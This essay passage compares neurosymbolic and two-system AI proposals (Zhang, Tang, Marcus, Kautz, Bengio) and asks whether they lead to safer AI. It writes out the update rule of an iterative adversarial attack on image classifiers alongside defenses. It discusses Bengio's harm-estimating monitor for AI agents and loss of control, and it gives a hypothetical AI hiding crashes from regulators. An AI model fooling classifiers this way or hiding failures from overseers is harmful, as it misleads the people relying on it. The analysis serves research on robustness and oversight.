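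Zhang's division between perception and cognition differs from the division between System 1 and System 2 because both perception and cognition can be fast or slow. A chess master who sees at a glance that White is winning makes a fast judgment, but it is cognitive because it concerns strategy. People also quickly recall that Paris is the capital of France, although that fact would belong in Zhang's symbol space. A doctor who spends ten minutes deciding whether an X-ray contains a faint shadow is working slowly and deliberately, but much of that work is perception.

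A language model that works through a problem step by step is doing something like System 2 reasoning, but it may be using only vectors. Its success would support Bengio's bet without showing that a machine needs the separate space of grounded symbols that the dual-space model requires.

### Tang's cognitive graph

Tang's group at Tsinghua built a system around the two-system idea. In the cognitive graph, System 1 is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and System 2 is a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between items. Tang's 2023 slides give an example question: who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles? The system would answer it roughly as follows:

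1. System 1 reads a passage about the cafe and picks out films shot there, including *Old School* and *Gone in 60 Seconds*.
2. The system adds the films to a graph. System 1 reads about each one and finds the directors, Todd Phillips and Dominic Sena.
3. System 2 combines the clues across the graph. *Old School* is the film from 2003, so the answer is Todd Phillips.

Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Graph for Multi-Hop Reading Comprehension at Scale*, tested the system on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. On a measure that scores both the answer and the sentences supporting it, the system got 34.9 out of 100, while the best competitor got 23.6. The improvement was large, but the system was still far from reliable.

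The result supports Marcus less than it may seem to. Both systems are neural networks, and the only explicit symbolic structure is the graph of names that connects them. Tang acknowledged in January 2020 that the method was still weak at reasoning. He thought real knowledge and reasoning would also need a store of common sense with trillions of entries, and that the current wave of AI might end without achieving reasoning or the ability to explain itself.

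In a talk translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang recalls that his lab had already "firmly paused" its work on knowledge graphs and graph neural networks in 2019, although it was doing well in both. He says everyone in the lab moved to large models. Tang kept the two-system framing, however. His 2023 slides show a plan with System 1 and System 2, now including GLM-130B, the group's language model with 130 billion weights.

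The same slides show why larger models were attractive. When asked the price of five units of watermelon at 10 yuan each, a model with 10 billion weights gave 30 yuan, while GLM-130B gave the correct answer, 50 yuan. A single example is weak evidence, but the improvement came without a separate arithmetic program.

### Does reasoning need a separate symbolic part?

Large models have since solved much harder problems than the watermelon example. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. OpenAI also proved L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The models behind these results learned from data and did not rely on a hand-built store of common sense.

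This counts against several predictions from 2020. Marcus wrote that systems that do not reason over detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". Today's models clearly don't resemble GPT-2, so either he was wrong or they have learned internal models of the world that nobody wrote for them. His claim that robust AI needs large databases of structured knowledge also looks weaker, as does Tang's call for trillions of common-sense entries. Tang's worry that this wave of AI might end without reasoning has not come true.

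Marcus replies that the successful systems are hybrids. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count language models that run computer code as hybrids, along with two Google DeepMind systems that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both DeepMind systems depend on their symbolic part. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, and AlphaProof combines a language model with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

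The Unique Games proof is harder to count as evidence for either side. It has a formal version for Lean, so a symbolic program can confirm that it is correct, but a proof checker could not have come up with the proof's central new construction.

In "Tools Are All You Need", a paper in the proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (eds. Nerode and Liu, 2024), Kautz ran a small experiment on what a symbolic tool adds to GPT-4. He gave it a puzzle about three houses in a row, in which Alice has the cat, the dog is not next door to the cat, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. Working alone, GPT-4 put the dog next to the cat. Kautz then told it how to call a solver, which looks for a way to make a logical formula true. GPT-4 translated the clues into a formula and reported the solver's answer: Alice and the cat, then Charles and the bird, then Bob and the dog.

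That answer satisfies every clue, but so does the answer with Bob and Charles swapped. The solver returned only one solution, and GPT-4 presented it without mentioning the other. A solver guarantees only that its answer fits the formula, so someone still has to give it the right question.

GPT-4 sometimes sent the solver the wrong query. Suppose that Jack is married and is looking at Anne, who is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. GPT-4's query tested whether the facts and the conclusion could be true together, which would show only that they are compatible. To show that the conclusion follows, the query needed to test whether the facts could be true while the conclusion was false. GPT-4 wrote the query correctly once Kautz had explained the method.

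Kautz concludes that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for true intelligence, and that building a theorem prover inside a network would be "computationally perverse". Belle and Marcus, however, argue that models do not reliably understand how to use their tools, and that neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary but not sufficient. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) also finds that unstable choice of tools, cascading errors and brittle interfaces limit reliability, especially as the number of tools grows. If these criticisms are right, the weak point is the connection between the network and the symbols, as it is in Zhang's designs.

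Critics can object that Marcus's reply makes his position too easy to defend. Belle and Marcus note a debate about whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logical solver. Nearly all software manipulates symbols, so if any call to a program makes a model neurosymbolic, almost every modern AI agent qualifies. Kautz's classification goes further and includes ordinary language models, a category that Arizona State University's *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022) mostly leaves out of its course. Marcus's case for symbolic tools has held up much better than his case for structured knowledge, since a general-purpose code interpreter is very different from the database of causal knowledge he called a prerequisite in 2020.

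Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Marcus answered that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. Mathematics also has clear standards of success, so the new proofs don't fully answer this objection. A model can check a proof step by step, but it often has no comparable way to check a claim about the world.

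Results are worse on factual questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly rather than of all questions. Its November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. These rates support Zhang and Marcus's shared complaint that a very capable model can still fail to detect, or indicate, that it lacks an answer.

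They don't show that a separate symbolic part is the remedy. The rate was only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so large models don't have to guess often. A model can also achieve a low rate by declining to answer more often, which makes it safer to rely on but no more knowledgeable. A store of verified facts could supply some of the missing answers if it contains them and the model looks them up when needed.

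## Is any of these proposals a route to safer AI?

These proposals are mainly routes to more reliable AI. Reliability is part of safety, but it doesn't determine what a powerful system will try to do. Of the proponents, only Yoshua Bengio has gone on to design a system around that problem.

The word "safety" covers three properties in this debate:

- **Robustness:** the system copes with difficult inputs, as Zhang wants. A robust self-driving taxi recognizes a stop sign with a sticker on it.
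- **Assurance:** people have evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what it should do. An assured taxi comes with evidence that it brakes at every stop sign it recognizes.
- **Alignment:** the system pursues the goals that its developers and users intend. An aligned AI manager of a taxi fleet would not hide crashes from regulators to keep its cars on the road.

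In his 2020 program, Zhang promises AI that is "safe, trustworthy, reliable, and extensible", and the program's technical work is about robustness and explanation. John Launchbury of DARPA had similar concerns about statistical systems, which he called "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable" in Technica Curiosa. He did not claim to solve alignment, and he set aside talk of machines displacing humanity as part of the "hype and bluster" about AI. DARPA's later neurosymbolic program, ANSR, added assurance as a goal. Gary Marcus wants AI that people can trust and treats reliability as only one condition for trust.

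### How an altered image fools a network

Zhang and Launchbury both rely on adversarial examples. Zhang's team made its altered photograph of the Alps by running the usual training method in reverse. The attack leaves the network's weights alone and changes the pixels to increase its error:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t) / ‖∇J(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

Here x_t is the image after t rounds and J is the network's error on the correct label. The gradient ∇J measures how each pixel affects that error, and dividing it by its size keeps any one round from dominating the running total g, which keeps a fraction μ of the earlier directions. Each pixel's value then changes by a small step α in whichever direction increases the error. After ten rounds no pixel has changed by more than 10α, which is too little for a person to notice, but the effects of many thousands of these changes add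 up inside the network.

After ten rounds of attack, Google's image classifier Inception v3 mislabeled an image as "dog", and its confidence scores did not reveal the error. The correct label had scored 94.39% and "dog" scored above 95%, so a user who ignored every answer below 95% would have rejected the correct label and accepted the wrong one. The system that misread Launchbury's panda gave its wrong answer a confidence score of 99%.

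### Two defenses from Zhang's team

One of the team's defenses cleans the image before the classifier processes it. Ordinary noise filters do this badly because adversarial noise grows as it passes through the classifier's layers, so even a small remainder can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their filter to make the classifier's upper layers respond to the cleaned image as they would to the original. The filter estimates the noise and subtracts it. It removed some of the attack and added changes that counteracted the rest. It won the defense track of an international competition in 2017 and another contest in Las Vegas in 2018.

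The other defense uses several networks together. This fails if the networks are so similar that one attack fools them all, so the team rewarded them for differing. In simplified form, training minimizes:

L = Σ_k L_k − D

L_k is the error of network k, and D measures how much the networks differ in the probabilities they give to wrong answers. Suppose three networks all recognize the Alps in an image. The training encourages their second choices to differ, for example "dog", "bridge" and "boat". An attack that pushes the image toward "dog" may then fool one network without fooling the other two. The team found that this training made the group harder to fool.

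But Zhang and colleagues admit that most defenses rest on trial and error, and that new attacks soon break many of them. They attribute this partly to deep learning, which fits functions to data without understanding the problem as a person does, and they conclude that AI needs knowledge as well as data. The diagnosis is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. Neural networks have repeatedly proved hard to secure, but that doesn't show that adding knowledge would make a system easier to secure, especially if it still depends on a neural network to recognize what is in front of it.

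### Do rules make a classifier harder to fool?

Road signs are a good test case for this. A stop sign is a red octagon with the word "STOP" on it. A system could use separate detectors for shape, color and text, with a rule that classifies a sign as a stop sign only if all three agree.

Suppose that each detector is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three fail together is:

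0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

That is one sign in 8,000. But all three detectors are right on only about 86% of signs (0.95³), so they disagree on about 14%. When they disagree, the car needs a safe way to respond, such as slowing down.

If one attack fools all three detectors, they could fail together up to 5% of the time, 400 times as often as if their errors were independent. They would also agree when they were wrong, so the rule would raise no alarm. Even if just 1% of signs fool every detector, joint failures are at least 80 times as common as the independent figure. The 5% rate is for ordinary signs, and an attacker who chooses the alteration can push each detector's error rate much higher.

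The rule therefore helps only to the extent that the detectors fail in different ways, and writing the rule doesn't make them fail differently. Zhang's team faced the same difficulty with its group of networks.

Gürel and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment of this kind in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. They combined a main road-sign classifier with weaker models that recognized features such as shape and content. Logical rules connected the models, and a probabilistic method weighed conflicting outputs. The system resisted physical alterations, digital attacks and natural corruption of the images better than networks trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. It also stayed accurate on clean images.

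This directly supports Zhang's expectation that knowledge can make a network more robust. But road signs suit the method unusually well because, unlike dogs or mountains, they were designed to have several features with the same meaning. The mixed results that Richards and colleagues reported in 2025 fit this explanation.

### Zhang on misuse and loss of control

Zhang has addressed loss of control as well as misuse and unreliability, but in speeches rather than in his technical designs.

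Zhang's early statements were about reliability. When he opened Tsinghua's center for research on robust and understandable AI in May 2019, Xinhua described its aim as building trust and "preventing abuse and malicious behavior of AI models".

He went further in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He said people used to expect a threat only once machines came close to human intelligence. Cui (2022), in *Experts*, quotes him as saying "we've started to lose control sooner than expected". Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* translates the remark more strongly, saying people have "already lost control".

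His examples, which included biased or inaccurate output, deepfakes, and systems that act destructively under attack, were less dramatic than the phrase. The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, is broad enough to cover them. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) gives the term two dimensions: a thing stops working according to rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. A chatbot that invents facts fits the first, while a system that prevents people from shutting it down fits both. Most of Zhang's 2022 examples are closer to the chatbot, although he also called for precautions against losing control of robots that might become sentient.

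Logogram reports that he wanted law and public scrutiny to deal with deliberate misuse. For accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluation, supervision throughout research, development and use, and plans for repairing the damage. At the time, he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but he thought deepfake fraud was already a serious problem.

Zhang has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and said that such machines should face restrictions. He expected "catastrophic consequences" if AI developed "subjective consciousness". Logogram thinks this phrase probably means long-term goals, awareness of its situation and an ability to plan, rather than feelings. This reading makes the warning more useful, because a system could pursue a harmful plan competently without feeling anything.

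These warnings are hard to reconcile with his view that intelligent machines can't be completely obedient and need "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". If he is right, making AI more intelligent also makes it harder to control. The third-generation program has no method for deciding how much freedom is safe. Zhang also has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems. That is a reason for some caution about his emphasis on security, though his technical examples are still real.

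He discussed alignment most directly in January 2026, in closing remarks at AGI-Next, a Beijing meeting of leading Chinese AI developers. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that people want AI to take on more complex tasks but fear that it may become a new "subject", an independent party alongside humanity. He distinguished AI that acts, AI that can bear responsibility, and AI that is conscious. He said that AI could already act, which he welcomed, but that making it bear responsibility was technically very difficult. People feared conscious AI most, he said, but he told companies that they might not need to think that far ahead.

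Zhang then questioned whether machines must align with humans at all. People can be greedy and deceptive, he said, so they are clearly not the highest standard. This is a good objection to copying human behavior. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of releasing it on Twitter, after it began to imitate abusive messages from users. But it's a weaker objection to alignment, because people can want a machine to be more honest than they are.

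Zhang concluded that governing researchers and users matters more than governing machines. Evaluation, supervision, law and responsible companies may all be sensible, but they would apply equally to a pure neural network, because none of them depends on combining knowledge with data. So although Zhang takes loss of control seriously, he does not show that third-generation AI would prevent it.

### Marcus on trust

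Marcus connects a system's design more closely to whether people should trust it. He worries about what he calls "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds in many cases but fails unpredictably in similar ones. One of his examples is a program that answered questions about a passage on American football. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, it correctly named John Elway. Somebody then added an irrelevant sentence about Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in a made-up "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the program changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

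A system with the explicit models that Marcus proposes would record which player was in which game, and the extra sentence would not change Elway's entry. Such models are a plausible route to robustness. But Marcus notes that reliability "doesn't guarantee trustworthiness", and he lists values and good engineering practice among the other prerequisites. He also quotes Robyn Speer, who maintains the common-sense database ConceptNet, as wanting such stores of knowledge to be "morally good" as well as technically good.

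A system does need knowledge to carry out its values well, whatever they are. A household robot can't follow the rule "do not injure anyone" unless it knows what causes injuries. If it drops a glass, it needs to work out that the pieces are sharp and that a barefoot child may step on them. The causal knowledge that Marcus asks for would help it do so, but it would also help a robot that was trying to hurt the child.

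### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's work has moved toward AI safety since his 2019 talk on System 2, and by 2025 his main concern was what AI systems might do if they could plan and reason. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

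People could use such a system to check an AI agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a safeguard would block the action if the estimate was too high. In simplified form, the estimate averages over the possible theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ_h P(harm | action, h) · P(h | data)

Suppose that there are two theories about an action. One has a 90% chance of being right and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%. The other has a 10% chance of being right and puts the risk at 20%. The average is:

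0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2.1%

A safeguard with a 1% risk limit would block the action. If the system had relied only on the more likely theory, it would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the action. Zhang and colleagues describe the same choice in Bayesian learning, where using only the most probable hypothesis is a common way to save computation. In a safety check, that shortcut could leave out an unlikely theory that predicts the danger.

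Scientist AI averages over hypotheses, as Zhang's Bayesian methods do, and builds explanatory models, as DARPA's third wave is meant to do. But its expected safety comes from having no goals of its own, not from containing symbols. Its builders could use neural networks for both parts.

The proposal has serious difficulties too. The system's probabilities have to be accurate in situations nobody has encountered before, and it has to predict the consequences of plans made by an agent that may be just as capable. Somebody could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. People would also still have to decide what counts as harm.

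### Why readable rules do not supply the right goals

Anyone who writes a symbolic specification faces the same decision. Imagine a clinic with one doctor and seven patients who arrive together. Six need ten minutes each, and one, who is seriously ill, needs an hour. The manager gives a scheduling program the clear goal of minimizing the average wait.

The program puts the six short appointments first. The patients wait 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes, an average of 30. If the seriously ill patient went first, the average would be about 73 minutes. A computer could therefore prove that this schedule is the best by the program's own standard, even though the sickest person waits longest.

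This program is robust, since it makes no mistakes about its inputs, and it has complete assurance, but its goal is wrong because the manager left something out. The readable rule helps a nurse spot the omission and add another rule that seriously ill patients go first. This is an advantage over a neural network whose reasons nobody can follow.

The correction works only if "seriously ill" keeps its intended meaning. In a hybrid system, a neural network might use medical records to classify patients as seriously ill. If the clinic then trained the network to reduce average waiting times, it could learn to classify fewer patients that way. The schedule would still obey both rules, and anyone could still read the rules.
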